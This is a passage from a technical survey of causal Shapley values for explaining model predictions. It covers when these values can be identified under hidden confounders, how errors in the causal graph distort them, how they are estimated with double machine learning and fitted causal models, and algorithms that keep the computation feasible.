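The sum runs over all values of the variables outside S, and the product has one factor for each of those variables. In x, the members of S have their observed values, and pre(xⱼ) stands for the values of all variables before Xⱼ in the causal order. When S contains only seniority, age and education keep their usual distribution, and the score is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.375 + 0.3 = 0.5875.

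An analyst who can rule out hidden confounders needs to know only the causal order of the variables, not the individual arrows, because the formula conditions each variable on all those before it. Knowing that an arrow is absent still helps, because it leaves fewer quantities to estimate.

An extreme case shows why positive probabilities are needed. Suppose B always equals 2A, and A may also affect Y directly. If Y averages 10A in the data, then Y = 3B + 4A + noise and Y = 5B + noise both fit. When A is 1 and B is 2, A receives 7 and B receives 3 under the first equation, but each receives 5 under the second. A case with B at 2 and A at 0 would help to tell the equations apart, but no such case occurs.

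### When a hidden confounder leaves an effect open

Witter and colleagues give a small example in which X affects Y and a hidden variable U affects both. In two different models, X = U, and U and the noise are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The models differ only in the equation for Y:

- Y = X − U + noise
- Y = noise

In the data, X − U is always zero, so both models produce the same distribution, with X and Y independent. But setting X to 1 breaks its link with U, and U still averages 0, so the mean of Y becomes 1 in the model with X − U and stays at 0 in the other. If X is the only player and was observed at 1, its causal Shapley value is therefore 1 or 0 depending on the model, and we can't tell which model is correct from data on X and Y, however much we have.

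The same problem would arise in the salary example if the firm had no record of age. Age would then be a hidden confounder of education and seniority, so the score of education alone would be undetermined.

Other hidden confounders do no harm. In the chain A → B → Y, suppose a hidden variable affects both A and Y, so that Y's noise term averages A instead of 0. Among cases with A = 1, Y now averages 7, although setting A to 1 would still give a mean of 6. The correct score can be found in two steps:

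1. Nothing confounds A and B, so the data show directly that setting A to 1 makes B average 2.
2. Among cases with the same A, the data show how Y varies with B, namely as 3B + A. Averaging over the usual values of A, whose mean is 0, gives 3B.

Combining the steps gives v(A) = 3 × 2 = 6, and the second step alone gives v(B) = 9. The shares are still 3 and 6. Pearl named this method front-door adjustment.

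### Checking all the coalitions

With d ancestors there are 2ᵈ coalitions, and any of them might have a score that cannot be determined from the data. The ID algorithm, by Ilya Shpitser and Pearl, checks whether the effect of a given intervention is identifiable from a graph, but running it on every coalition quickly becomes impractical as d grows.

Jung and colleagues found a condition that avoids this. Every coalition's score is identifiable if no variable is linked by hidden confounding to its own child (a variable it directly affects). Two variables are linked by hidden confounding if a series of variables connects them and each neighbouring pair in the series shares a hidden confounder. The time needed to check the condition grows at most with the cube of the number of variables. The chain with a hidden confounder of A and Y meets the condition, because A's only child is B. The salary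 graph without age does not, because seniority is a child of education and shares a hidden confounder with it.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The graph W → Z → X → Y, with one hidden confounder of W and X and another of W and Y, fails the condition because the confounders link X to its child Y through W. The effect of X on Y can still be found. If an experiment fixed Z, X and Y would have no common cause, since the confounders meet only at W, which would no longer affect X or Y. The association between X and Y in that experiment would therefore be the effect of X. The experiment's result can be computed from the existing data, because adjusting for W is enough to find the effects of Z.

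Witter and colleagues proved in 2026 that if each of the d single-variable interventions is identifiable, so are all 2ᵈ coalitions. With 20 causes, this means running the ID algorithm 20 times instead of more than a million. In the graph above, the effects of W, Z and X on Y are each identifiable, so all eight coalitions are too.

The proof concerns hedges, the structures in a graph that make an intervention non-identifiable. A hedge consists of two nested groups of variables, each connected by hidden confounding, where the intervention sets at least one variable in the larger group but none in the smaller. Witter and colleagues show that if a hedge makes the intervention on a coalition non-identifiable, it does the same to the intervention on at least one single variable. That variable is either in the coalition or one whose every path to the target runs through it. Parafita and colleagues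 had earlier suggested testing each coalition as the calculation reached it and stopping at the first failure, which could waste much of the work already done.

### What "identifiable" covers

Jung and colleagues call the shares identifiable only if every coalition's score is identifiable, meaning that the graph and the observational distribution determine the score whatever the model's equations. Witter and colleagues use the same non-parametric sense and require the distribution to be positive. Both results assume that the graph is correct and the distribution is fully known, so scores can be identifiable under a graph that is wrong, or be identifiable but hard to estimate from the available data.

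Witter and colleagues also state their theorem for one share at a time: a variable's share is identifiable if and only if all d single-variable interventions are. The "only if" half is too strong. Suppose a hidden variable affects B and Y in the chain A → B → Y. The data then leave v(B) open, but A's share is

φ_A = ½ · [v(A) − v(∅)] + ½ · [v(A, B) − v(B)]

Once B is set, A cannot affect Y, so the last two scores are equal and cancel, even though neither is known. Nothing confounds A, so v(A) is the ordinary mean of Y when A is 1. A's share is therefore 3, and only B's share is undetermined. An analyst whose graph fails the check may still be able to report some of the shares.

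Extra assumptions can also make the shares computable when a graph fails the check. In the same example, raising A by one unit raises B by 2 and Y by 6. If the equations are linear, B's coefficient must be 6 / 2 = 3, which gives v(B) = 9 and a share of 6 for B. Here A is an instrumental variable, one that affects the target only through the cause in question and shares no hidden confounder with the target. Witter and colleagues mention both instrumental variables and assumptions about the form of the equations as options in such cases.

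### Ordering groups instead of variables

Heskes and colleagues think it is hardly realistic to expect practitioners to provide a complete causal model, so they ask for two simpler inputs. One is a causal order of groups of variables, with no order inside a group. The other is a judgement, for each group, on whether its members are correlated because of hidden common causes or because they influence one another.

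These inputs define a causal chain graph, which has arrows between groups and undirected links within them. The distribution of the left-out variables under an intervention is then a product with one factor per group:

- confounded group: P(left-out members | groups that affect this one)
- group with mutual influence: P(left-out members | groups that affect this one, members in the coalition)

In both factors, variables from earlier groups take their observed values if they are in the coalition and are drawn at random otherwise. The factors differ in whether setting one member of a group changes the distribution of the others.

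Suppose A forms one group, B and C form a later one, and the model's prediction is 3B. For a given A, B averages 2A, as before, and C averages A, and each unit by which C exceeds A goes with an extra half unit of B. The observed values are a = 1, b = 3 and c = 3.

If B and C are confounded, setting C tells us nothing about B, so v(C) = 0 and v(A, C) = v(A) = 6. If they influence each other, then setting C to 3 raises B's mean from 0 to 1.5, which makes v(C) = 4.5. With A also set to 1, B's mean is 2 + ½ × (3 − 1) = 3, so v(A, C) = 9. The shares are:

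| Judgement about B and C | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Mutual influence | 2.75 | 4.25 | 2 |

The data are the same in both rows, so the choice requires knowledge of the subject. For a model of bicycle rentals, Heskes and colleagues placed the season before the weather. They assumed that the weather variables influence one another, and found the relations among them too complex to specify.

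Unlike the formula, the pseudocode draws the left-out members of a confounded group independently of one another, even though variables with a hidden common cause stay correlated when nobody sets them. This doesn't affect the means of linear models, but it would give the wrong score for a prediction such as B × C.

Chain graphs of this kind also can't represent two variables when one affects the other and a hidden confounder affects both, as with education and seniority if age is unrecorded. When these two are the only players, education's correct share is 0.359. Placing education first gives it 0.369, because their whole association is treated as an effect of education. Placing them in one confounded group gives it 0.3125, because none of the association is treated as an effect of education.

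### When the graph is wrong

The chain A → B → Y shows what different mistakes in the graph do to the shares. Suppose the noise terms are normal and the analyst has unlimited data, but draws the wrong graph:

| Analyst's graph | A | B | Do the data contradict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | 6 | No |
| Extra arrow A → Y | 3 | 6 | No |
| A → B missing | 0 | 9 | Yes, A and B are correlated |
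| A → B reversed | 0 | 9 | No |
| B → Y missing | 0 | 0 | Yes, B and Y are correlated |
| B → Y reversed | 0 | 0 | Yes, A and Y are correlated |

An analyst who is sure of the causal order of two variables but not whether the first affects the second should draw the arrow, as long as there are enough data to estimate its strength. If there is no effect, the analyst will estimate a strength of zero, so the extra arrow does no harm.

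A missing arrow can do more damage when it hides a common cause. Suppose Y = 3B + 4A + noise, for which the correct shares are 7 for A and 6 for B, and the analyst omits the arrow A → Y. If A and the noise in B both have variance 1, a regression of Y on B alone gives a coefficient of 4.6 instead of 3, because it includes part of A's direct effect. The shares become 4.6 for A and 9.2 for B, so the analyst wrongly concludes that B matters more. A test would detect this error, since A still helps to predict Y when B is known.

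Reversed arrows are harder to detect. In the salary example, an analyst might believe that the firm sends its senior staff to university, and so draw the arrow from seniority to education. The changed graph fits the data exactly as well as the original, but the shares differ:

| Cause | Education → seniority | Seniority → education |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.1406 | 0.1320 |
| Education | 0.2563 | 0.1685 |
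| Seniority | 0.1106 | 0.2070 |

The reversal makes seniority the largest cause instead of the smallest. Only outside knowledge, such as the dates of degrees and promotions, could show which column is right.

The size of such errors in practice is still an open question in this literature. Parafita and colleagues list sensitivity to a wrong graph as a limitation of their method, and Witter and colleagues leave studying it to future work. The XOR simulations by Heskes and colleagues cover only mistakes about an arrow of little or no strength, which are the mildest kind.

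### Learning the graph from data

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer the graph from the data. One of the best known is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link if the two variables are independent, either outright or given some other variables. It then directs as many of the remaining links as the independences allow.

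For the chain, PC removes the link between A and Y, which are independent once B is known. It can't direct the other two links, because three graphs imply the same pattern:

- A → B → Y, with shares of 3 and 6
- A ← B → Y, with shares of 0 and 9
- A ← B ← Y, with shares of 0 and 0

*Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses PC as part of a method for explaining predictions. A second algorithm, IDA, estimates the strength of each arrow in every graph that PC cannot rule out, and the method averages each arrow's estimates across the graphs. This produces a single answer but hides how the estimates differ between graphs.

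The resulting values are not causal Shapley values even when the graph is right. Ng and colleagues weight each feature's share by its total effect per unit, divided by the sum of all the features' effects, and then rescale the results to the correct total. In the chain, one unit of A changes Y by 6 and one unit of B changes it by 3, so A's share of 3 is multiplied by 2/3 and B's share of 6 by 1/3. Both products are 2, and after rescaling each variable receives 4.5. Unless the features are standardised first, the weights also depend on the units of measurement. Recording A in tenths of a unit would change the division to about 0.8 for A and 8.2 for B.

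PC can also direct an arrow wrongly, however much data it has, because it assumes that there are no hidden confounders and that effects don't cancel. Suppose Y = 3B − 6A + noise, so that A's direct effect exactly offsets its effect through B. The correct shares are −3 for A and 6 for B. But A and Y are uncorrelated, so PC infers the graph A → B ← Y, in which neither A nor B causes Y. Exact cancellation is rare, but with limited data a near cancellation can look the same.

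A learned graph can be very implausible. Witter and colleagues used the GRaSP algorithm to learn graphs for public data sets and kept only the target's ancestors. For a data set on Brazilian houses, the ancestors of a house's floor area included its rent, property tax and fire insurance. The implausible graph doesn't affect their results, because they treated each learned model as the truth and measured only how accurately their algorithms computed its Shapley values. But it would matter to anyone who used the shares to explain the floor area.

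Parafita and colleagues recommend treating a learned graph as a draft to refine with expert knowledge or randomised experiments. In the chain, knowing that Y comes last rules out A ← B ← Y and leaves 0 and 3 as the possible shares for A. Setting A in an experiment and checking whether B changes would decide between them.

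## How are the values estimated from data?

Even if the graph is right and every coalition's score is identifiable, an analyst must still estimate the scores from a finite sample. The analyst can either estimate each coalition's estimand separately or fit a single structural causal model to all the data and use it to simulate every intervention.

### One formula per coalition

Jung and colleagues offer three estimators based on the estimands. In the salary example, the coalition that contains only education has a score of about 0.799. The workforce of 800 has 150 graduates among its 200 older employees and 150 among its 600 younger ones. Of these graduates, 85.5% of the older group and 78% of the younger group are highly paid.

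Inverse probability weighting uses only the graduates and divides each one's outcome by the probability of having a degree at her age. An older graduate counts as 1/0.75 = 1⅓ employees and a younger one as 1/0.25 = 4. The 150 older graduates therefore represent all 200 older employees, and the 150 younger graduates all 600 younger ones. The estimate is 0.799, the same age-weighted average as in the previous section.

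Outcome regression instead fits a model of pay given education and age. It predicts the chance of high pay for all 800 employees as if each had a degree, then averages the predictions. This gives the same result as weighting, which requires a model of who gets a degree.

Double machine learning, a technique from econometrics, uses both models. For each employee it calculates

m(a) + (e / p(a)) · (y − m(a))

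and averages the results. Here m(a) is the predicted chance of high pay for a graduate of age a, p(a) is the estimated probability of a degree at that age, and e is 1 for graduates and 0 for everyone else. The first term is the regression estimate. The second uses the weighted prediction errors of actual graduates to correct it.

Suppose the regression ignores age and predicts 0.8175 for every graduate. This is 0.0375 too low for older graduates and 0.0375 too high for younger ones. With the right weights, the corrections sum to 200 × 0.0375 − 600 × 0.0375 = −15, or about −0.019 per employee, which brings the estimate back to 0.799.

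Now suppose the regression is right but the weights ignore age, so that every graduate counts as 2⅔ employees. Within each age group the prediction errors average zero, so the correction is zero whatever weight the group receives. The estimate is again 0.799. Only when both models ignore age does the method fail:

| Estimator | Both models right | Only the weights ignore age | Only the regression ignores age | Both ignore age |
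|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse probability weighting | 0.799 | 0.8175 | 0.799 | 0.8175 |
| Outcome regression | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.8175 | 0.8175 |
| Double machine learning | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.8175 |

This property is called double robustness. It follows from the form of the error, which for this coalition is the average over all employees of

(error in m) × (error in p) / (estimated p)

If either error is zero, so is the product. The product is also small when both models are only slightly wrong. If both estimates lie midway between the right values and those that ignore age, the error of outcome regression halves, from 0.019 to 0.009, but the error of double machine learning falls to 0.004.

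Flexible machine-learning models often improve slowly as data accumulate. If the errors of both models shrink with the fourth root of the sample size, sixteen times as much data halves each error and cuts their product to a quarter. The error of a simple average falls at the same rate as this product. Jung and colleagues call this property debiasedness. They fit the models on one half of the data and compute the average on the other half, so that no model is evaluated on the cases it was trained on. They then swap the halves and average the two results.

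### Larger coalitions

Weighting multiplies one factor per coalition member, so the weights can become extreme when a coalition has several members. If a coalition has ten members, and each member's observed value has a probability of one half given the variables before it, only about one case in 1,024 matches all ten values, and that case gets a weight of 1,024.

Regression works backwards through the causal order. For the coalition of age and seniority, it first predicts pay with seniority set to 1, given each employee's age and education. It then averages these predictions among older employees, which leaves education at its usual level for that age. The result is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.3 = 0.775. Double machine learning adds a correction at each step, and its error is a sum of products, one for each member of the coalition.

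These estimators cover graphs without hidden confounders, and graphs in which no cause affects another and nothing confounds the target. Other graphs may need several formulas. For example, one graph simulated by Jung and colleagues has three causes and one hidden confounder, and its eight coalitions require four different formulas.

The estimators also assume that the causes are discrete, because weighting keeps only the cases that match the observed values exactly. With a continuous variable such as temperature, there may be none. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024), which develops similar corrections for explaining a change between two periods, describes the approach as hard to extend beyond discrete variables. It adds that regression alone is not a satisfactory substitute, because its estimates typically converge slowly when there are many variables or few assumptions about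 the form of the relationship. Zhang and Gao (2026), in *Estimation and Inference for Causal Explainability*, apply a one-step correction to a related family of causal measures and provide statistical inference for them.

### Simulations of the three estimators

Jung and colleagues tested their estimators in 2022 on simulated data with three binary causes and the target

Y = 3V₁ + 0.4V₂ + V₃ + noise

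The simulations used three graphs. In two of them, V₁ and V₃ affect V₂, and one of these two also has a hidden confounder of V₁ and V₃. In the third, V₁ and V₃ share a hidden confounder and V₂ is independent of both. Each simulation ran 50 times, with sample sizes from 100 to 1,000. The models were fitted by gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

With ordinary fitted models, the three estimators performed similarly. When the experimenters added errors that shrank in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the sample size, double machine learning converged fastest and varied least. It also converged when they misspecified either the regression or the weights. These results confirm the theory under the conditions it describes, but the extra protection against model errors may make little difference when both models are good.

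Each share was an average over 20 randomly drawn orders of arrival, which adds an error that more data can't remove. In the chain A → B → Y, A adds either 6 or 0 depending on the order, so with 20 random orders its estimated share of 3 would have a standard error of about 0.67 even if every coalition score were exact. Three causes have only six possible orders, and averaging over all six would have eliminated this error.

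Jung and colleagues also compared how the estimates and conditional Shapley values ranked the causes. A rank correlation of 1 means full agreement with the true causal Shapley values, and −1 means the reverse order:

| Graph | Double machine learning | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|
| V₁ and V₃ affect V₂, hidden confounder | 1.0 | −0.28 |
| V₁ and V₃ affect V₂, no hidden confounder | 0.8 | −0.74 |
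| No cause affects another, hidden confounder | 0.93 | 0.52 |

The estimates recover the ranking well, which is good evidence that the estimator works, but the table's figures for conditional values are harder to accept. When causal and conditional values are both computed exactly from the published equations for the middle graph, their rankings have an average correlation of about +0.8 across the population, as high as that of the estimates. The reported −0.74 therefore probably reflects how the conditional values were estimated or compared rather than a difference between the two definitions, so it is poor evidence that conditional values would mislead here.

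A larger simulation used the nine causes of customer retention from the video-streaming example, with 100 runs, 100 random orders and up to 10,000 samples. Double machine learning had the smallest error and variance at every sample size, even without added errors. Some of the variables were continuous, a case the theory doesn't cover.

### One fitted model for every coalition

Parafita and colleagues avoid separate formulas by what they call the estimand-agnostic approach. They build a structural causal model with the known graph, but with adjustable functions such as neural networks in place of the unknown equations. They then train it to make the observed data as probable as possible. To score a coalition, they follow the model's own procedure:

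1. Draw a value for every noise term and hidden confounder.
2. Go through the variables in causal order, computing each from its direct causes. If a variable is in the coalition, use its observed value instead.
3. Compute the target.
4. Repeat with new draws and average the results.

For the coalition of education alone, the simulation makes a quarter of employees older and gives every employee a degree. Of these simulated graduates, 85% of the older ones and 60% of the younger ones become senior. The chance of high pay is 0.855 for the older graduates and 0.78 for the younger ones, which again averages about 0.799 across all employees. The same trained model can estimate the values of the other seven coalitions and handle continuous variables.

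If the scores are identifiable, any two models with the same graph and the same observational distribution give the same scores, so the fitted equations don't have to be the true ones.

For example, the true equation for education gives a younger employee a degree if her random number is below 0.25, but a fitted model might give her one if the number is above 0.75. The fitted equation is wrong, but a quarter of younger employees still have degrees, and every coalition's score is unchanged. The two models differ only in their counterfactuals. Under the true equation, an older graduate with the number 0.1 would still have had a degree if she had been younger, but under the fitted equation she would not.

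The same argument applies to hidden confounders. The model must include a variable in the right place in the graph, but the analyst can give it a convenient distribution, such as the normal, as long as the functions are flexible enough to reproduce the data.

If a score is not identifiable, the method still returns a number, which depends on which of several equally good fits the training happens to reach. Nothing in the fit would reveal this, so Witter and colleagues' check on single-variable interventions is useful before training.

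### How accurate the fitted models were

The guarantee assumes unlimited data and a model that reproduces the distribution exactly. To test what happens when these conditions don't hold, Parafita and colleagues simulated a system with five causes, Z, X, A, B and C, linked by non-linear equations, and a further variable that affects both X and B. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the target from Z, X and C, and used its prediction as the outcome to explain. They ran one version of the test with the common cause of X and B recorded and another with it hidden.

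They repeated the test 30 times with data sets of 1,000 samples, and compared four kinds of structural causal model:

- a linear model with normal noise
- a distributional model, in which the analyst chooses a family of distributions for each variable and a neural network sets its parameters
- a deep causal graph with normalizing flows, which are flexible transformations that turn simple noise into a complicated distribution
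- a causal normalizing flow, which uses one such transformation for all the variables together

Parafita and colleagues measured accuracy by the mean squared difference between the estimated and true shares, which they report in plots. The linear model did worst. When the common cause was recorded, the two flow-based models did best, and the single flow for all variables gave the more consistent results. The distributional model came close to them, which they think was probably because the data were synthetic. When the common cause was hidden, the single flow could not be used, and the deep causal graph was the most accurate.

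Models that assigned a higher probability to new data also estimated the shares better. An analyst can't measure the error in the shares, but can use the fit to new data as a rough guide to it. The guide is only rough because a model can fit most of the distribution well and still estimate poorly the few relationships on which a particular share depends.

The test was also easier than explaining a real outcome. Every fitted model had the correct graph and used the known prediction function for the target, so only the equations of the causes had to be learned.

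In a separate run with 100 causes, linear equations and a linear model, the average error was 0.000271. If this is again a mean squared error, the typical error in a share is about 0.016. That may not be small, because a deviation of one unit split evenly among 100 causes would give each only 0.01.

### Choosing between the approaches

Parafita and colleagues did not test their method against estimand-based estimators. They considered a direct comparison unsuitable because these estimators must be adapted to each coalition by hand. This objection is strong for graphs with hidden confounders but weaker for graphs without them, where the procedure of Jung and colleagues works for any coalition automatically. The continuous variables in the test would have ruled out weighting and double machine learning, but not regression. No experiment has yet shown which approach is more accurate on the same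 data.

Double machine learning has a clear theoretical advantage over a fitted structural causal model, which has no second model to correct its errors. If a fitted structural causal model wrongly left age out of the equation for seniority, it would score education at 0.8175, just like the faulty regression. Parafita and colleagues call the lack of double robustness a definite disadvantage of their approach.

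Errors can also accumulate as a simulation moves through the graph. Suppose a fitted model overestimates both coefficients in the chain by 10%. The score of A alone is then 1.1 × 1.1 × 6 = 7.26 instead of 6, and the score of B is 9.9 instead of 9. A's share becomes 3.63, which is 21% too high. Fitting all the variables with a single function is meant to limit this problem, but the version that Parafita and colleagues tested was far slower than the deep causal graph and could not include hidden confounders.

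Double robustness does not protect against a wrong graph. If the firm had no record of age, both the weights and the regression would have to omit it, and double machine learning would return 0.8175 however large the sample.

For a few discrete causes without hidden confounders, double machine learning seems the safer choice. For larger graphs, continuous variables or identifiable scores that involve hidden confounders, a fitted structural causal model is often the only practical choice. Both approaches estimate the same scores, so an analyst who has fitted a structural causal model can use double machine learning to check its estimates for a few of the coalitions that have a suitable formula. If the two estimates differ greatly, at least one of the fitted models is wrong.

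## How can the computation be kept feasible?

A fitted causal model can estimate the score of any coalition, but an outcome with d ancestors has 2ᵈ coalitions. Twenty ancestors give about a million, and a hundred give about 10³⁰. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact Shapley values at about 20 features. Each score may require hundreds of simulated cases, and because the scores depend on the observed values, most of the work must be repeated for each outcome to be explained.

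An analyst can settle for a sample of the coalitions, or use the causal graph to find coalitions that must have the same score.

### Sampling the orders of arrival

Shapley's formula averages contributions over all orders of arrival, so one can estimate the result from a random sample of orders. Irwin Mann and Shapley applied this idea to the US Electoral College in 1960.

Each order of d causes requires d + 1 scores, one for the empty coalition and one after each cause is added. The contributions in each order sum to the exact total, so only the division among the causes is uncertain. For a yes-or-no outcome, every contribution lies between −1 and 1, so its standard deviation is at most 1. Averaging over 10,000 random orders therefore gives each cause's estimate a standard error of at most 0.01, however many causes there are. That may be too imprecise when there are many causes, because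 100 causes that split a deviation of 1 evenly would receive 0.01 each.

Different orders often pass through the same coalition, so Parafita and colleagues store each score in a cache and reuse it. A random order passes through a given coalition of s members with probability 1/C(d, s), where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. After N orders, the expected proportion of all coalitions in the cache is

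1 − (1/2ᵈ) · Σ C(d, s) · (1 − 1/C(d, s))ᴺ

where the sum runs over all sizes s from 0 to d. An analyst can use this formula to decide how many orders to draw. The cache mostly saves work on very small and very large coalitions, because there are few of them. With 20 causes, about 13 of the 21 coalitions in the next order are still new after 1,000 orders.

### Coalitions that must have the same score

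In the chain A → B → Y, setting A doesn't change Y once B is set, so the coalition of both causes has the same score as B alone. This means only three of the four coalitions need to be evaluated.

More generally, a coalition S blocks a cause X if every path of arrows from X to the target Y passes through a member of S. When it does, v(S ∪ {X}) = v(S). The argument is the same as for non-ancestors, except that the calculation of Y stops at the members of S before it reaches X.

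An earlier method for conditional Shapley values used a similar idea to skip contributions known to be zero. But Parafita and colleagues prove that every coalition appears in at least one contribution that can't be skipped, so an exact calculation would still have to evaluate all of them. In the chain, for example, A's contribution after B can be skipped, but B's contribution after A is v(A, B) − v(A), so v(A, B) is still needed.

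They instead replace each coalition with its irreducible set, which contains only the members that the others don't block, and store the score under that set. In the chain, {A, B} becomes {B}, whose score may already be in the cache. Their Frontier-Reducibility Algorithm finds the irreducible set by going through the coalition's members from last to first in causal order:

1. If the member is a direct cause of the target, keep it, since nothing can block it.
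2. Otherwise, follow the arrows outward from it, stopping at any later member of the coalition.
3. If this search reaches the target, keep the member. If the search runs out of arrows first, remove it.

Parafita and colleagues illustrate the steps on a larger graph, unrelated to the running example, whose causes are labelled alphabetically in causal order. For the coalition {A, C, E, F}, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

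| Member | Later members | Do they block it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | none | No | Keep |
| E | F | Yes | Remove |
| C | E, F | No | Keep |
| A | C, E, F | Yes | Remove |

The coalitions {C, F}, {A, C, F}, {C, E, F} and {A, C, E, F} all reduce to the irreducible set {C, F}, so they have the same score and one evaluation covers all four. The answers about blocking depend only on the graph, so the program can reuse them for other cases, but it must recompute the scores.

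### How much the reduction saves

Parafita and colleagues tested the algorithm on random graphs with 5 to 20 causes, in which each possible arrow was present with probability p. As the number of causes grew, the proportion of coalitions that needed their own evaluation approached p. At p = 0.1, the algorithm avoided about 90% of the evaluations. But each additional cause doubles the number of coalitions, so adding four causes more than cancels out this tenfold reduction.

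In a timing test on linear models with p = 0.25, the sampling method drew enough orders to cover about half of all coalitions. With the reduction, the calculation was about ten times faster than without a cache and twice as fast as with an ordinary cache.

The gain was much smaller in a single run with 100 causes and 1,000 orders. The run took 26 minutes and 1 second without a cache, 25 minutes and 20 seconds with an ordinary cache, and 21 minutes and 14 seconds with the reduction, which itself took only 8 seconds. The ordinary cache saved little time because only about 4% of the coalitions in such a sample are repeats. The reduction also merges coalitions that differ only in blocked members, but it shortened the run by only 18%. Parafita and colleagues do not claim to have removed the exponential growth of the exact calculation.

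If every ancestor is a direct cause of the target, no coalition can be reduced and the algorithm saves no computation. This is common when explaining predictions, because every input a model uses is a direct cause of its output. Parafita and colleagues reply that a well-designed model should leave out inputs that affect the outcome only through other inputs, since they add no information and may encourage overfitting. That advice is little help to someone who has to explain an existing model.

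### Exact values from classes of coalitions

Witter and colleagues use irreducible sets to rewrite the Shapley formula itself. They give each coalition a smallest and a largest equivalent:

- The basis is its irreducible set.
- The closure is the coalition together with every cause that it blocks.

Every coalition between the basis and the closure has the same score, and together these coalitions form a class. In one of their examples, the basis is {X₃} and the closure is {X₁, X₂, X₃, X₄}, so the class contains eight coalitions. Each coalition belongs to exactly one class, so a share is a weighted sum with one term per class:

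φᵢ = Σ wᵢ(c) · v(c)

If a class has b causes in its basis and m causes outside its closure, the weight for cause i is

- (b − 1)! m! / (b + m)! if i is in the basis
- −b! (m − 1)! / (b + m)! if i is outside the closure
- 0 if i is in the closure but not in the basis

The positive weight is the fraction of orders in which i arrives after the rest of the basis but before any outside cause, so its arrival brings the coalition into the class. The negative weight is the fraction in which i is an outside cause that arrives after the whole basis but before any other outside cause, so its arrival takes the coalition out of the class. The remaining causes don't appear in the formula because their place in the order makes no difference.

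The running example has three classes:

| Basis | Closure | Score | Weight for A | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | empty | 0 | −½ | −½ |
| {A} | {A} | 6 | ½ | −½ |
| {B} | {A, B} | 9 | 0 | 1 |

A's share is ½ × 6 = 3, and B's share is 9 − ½ × 6 = 6.

The algorithm finds the classes without listing all 2ᵈ coalitions by searching downwards from the coalition of all causes. At each step, it finds the basis of the current closure and removes one basis member, which always leaves the closure of another class. In the chain, it starts with {A, B}, whose basis is {B}. Removing B leaves {A}, and then removing A leaves the empty coalition. The algorithm never visits {B} separately because {B} belongs to the class of {A, B}.

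The search finds every class. If a closure lacks some causes, adding the missing cause that comes first in causal order gives a larger closure whose basis contains the added cause, so the search can step down from the larger closure to the smaller one. Each class requires one pass through the graph and one evaluation. With r classes, e arrows and an evaluation time of T, the total time is proportional to r(d + e + T).

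The same classes, weighted differently, also give interactions between causes. The interaction between A and B is v(A, B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅) = −6, the same correction for double counting that appeared in the uniqueness argument.

### How many classes there are

Witter and colleagues state that the number of classes ranges from d to 2ᵈ, but the lower figure leaves out the empty coalition. Each cause alone forms an irreducible set, and the empty coalition is its own class, so there are at least d + 1 classes. A single chain has this minimum number, for example three classes for two causes. The maximum of 2ᵈ occurs exactly when every ancestor is a direct cause of the target.

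Most graphs lie somewhere in between. Suppose 20 causes form separate chains that each end at the target. Within a chain, only the last cause that has been set matters, so a chain of length L offers L + 1 possibilities, counting the one in which none of its causes is set. Multiplying across the chains gives the number of classes:

| Arrangement of the 20 causes | Classes |
|---|---|
| One chain of 20 | 21 |
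| Two chains of 10 | 121 |
| Four chains of 5 | 1,296 |
| Ten chains of 2 | 59,049 |
| 20 direct causes | 1,048,576 |

A target with n direct causes has at least 2^n classes, because every combination of direct causes is irreducible. With 30 direct causes, that is more than a billion classes, whatever the rest of the graph looks like.

Witter and colleagues counted the classes for 156 data sets from TALENT, a benchmark collection of tabular data, using graphs that an algorithm had learned from the data. The number of classes was often far below 2ᵈ. How well this result applies to real causal graphs depends on whether the learned graphs have a realistic number of arrows.

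### Working within a fixed budget

If there are too many classes to evaluate, one has to estimate the shares from a limited number of scores. Ordinary sampling wastes part of this budget on coalitions from classes it has already seen. Witter and colleagues avoid such repeats with a boundary sampler:

1. Draw one random coalition of each size, and put their classes in a pool.
2. Pick a class from the pool at random, favouring those with large weights, and evaluate it.
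3. Find the neighbouring classes by removing a basis member from its closure or adding an outside cause, and put any new ones in the pool.
4. Repeat until the budget is spent or the pool is empty.

Every evaluation therefore covers a new class. If the pool runs out first, the sampler has found all the classes and the weighted sum gives the exact shares. Otherwise, the program generates many coalitions from the classes it has found, whose scores it has already computed, and passes them to an existing estimator.

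They tried two such estimators. LeverageSHAP fits a regression to the scores, like KernelSHAP, but chooses the coalitions more carefully. RegressionMSR fits an auxiliary model to the scores and corrects it by random sampling. On the TALENT data, where fitted causal models served as the truth, the median squared errors relative to the size of the shares were:

| Budget as a share of all classes | RegressionMSR | RegressionMSR with boundary sampler | LeverageSHAP | LeverageSHAP with boundary sampler |
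|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0079 | 0.00038 | 0.0082 | 0.0098 |
| 50% | 0.00088 | 0.000011 | 0.0019 | 0.0048 |
| 75% | 0.00014 | 0.00000057 | 0.00048 | 0.00099 |

The boundary sampler made RegressionMSR about 20 times more accurate at the smallest budget and about 250 times more accurate at the largest. It increased LeverageSHAP's median error at all three budgets, although Witter and colleagues describe their estimators as consistently better. When the budget equalled the number of classes, at least three quarters of the results were exact to within rounding error, but a few had relative errors of up to 0.0037.

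The comparison also counts evaluations rather than running time. The new estimators took longer for the same number of evaluations because they had to search the graph, so they are most useful when each evaluation is slow. The tests included only data sets small enough to score every coalition, because they needed exact shares for comparison. They don't show how well the sampler works with 100 causes, when any feasible number of evaluations may cover only a tiny fraction of the classes.

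### Why no method can be fast for every model

Complexity theory offers some evidence on whether a better algorithm could remove these limits. A problem is tractable if the time to solve it grows no faster than some power of its size. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true. Computer scientists widely believe that #P-hard problems are not tractable.

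Most recent theorems concern Shapley values other than causal ones. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) study conditional values, marginal values (which they call "interventional") and values based on fixed reference inputs. For decision trees and linear regression, marginal values are tractable even when the features depend on one another in fairly complicated ways. Conditional values are tractable for both if the features are independent, but they are hard to compute for decision trees when the distribution comes directly from a data set.

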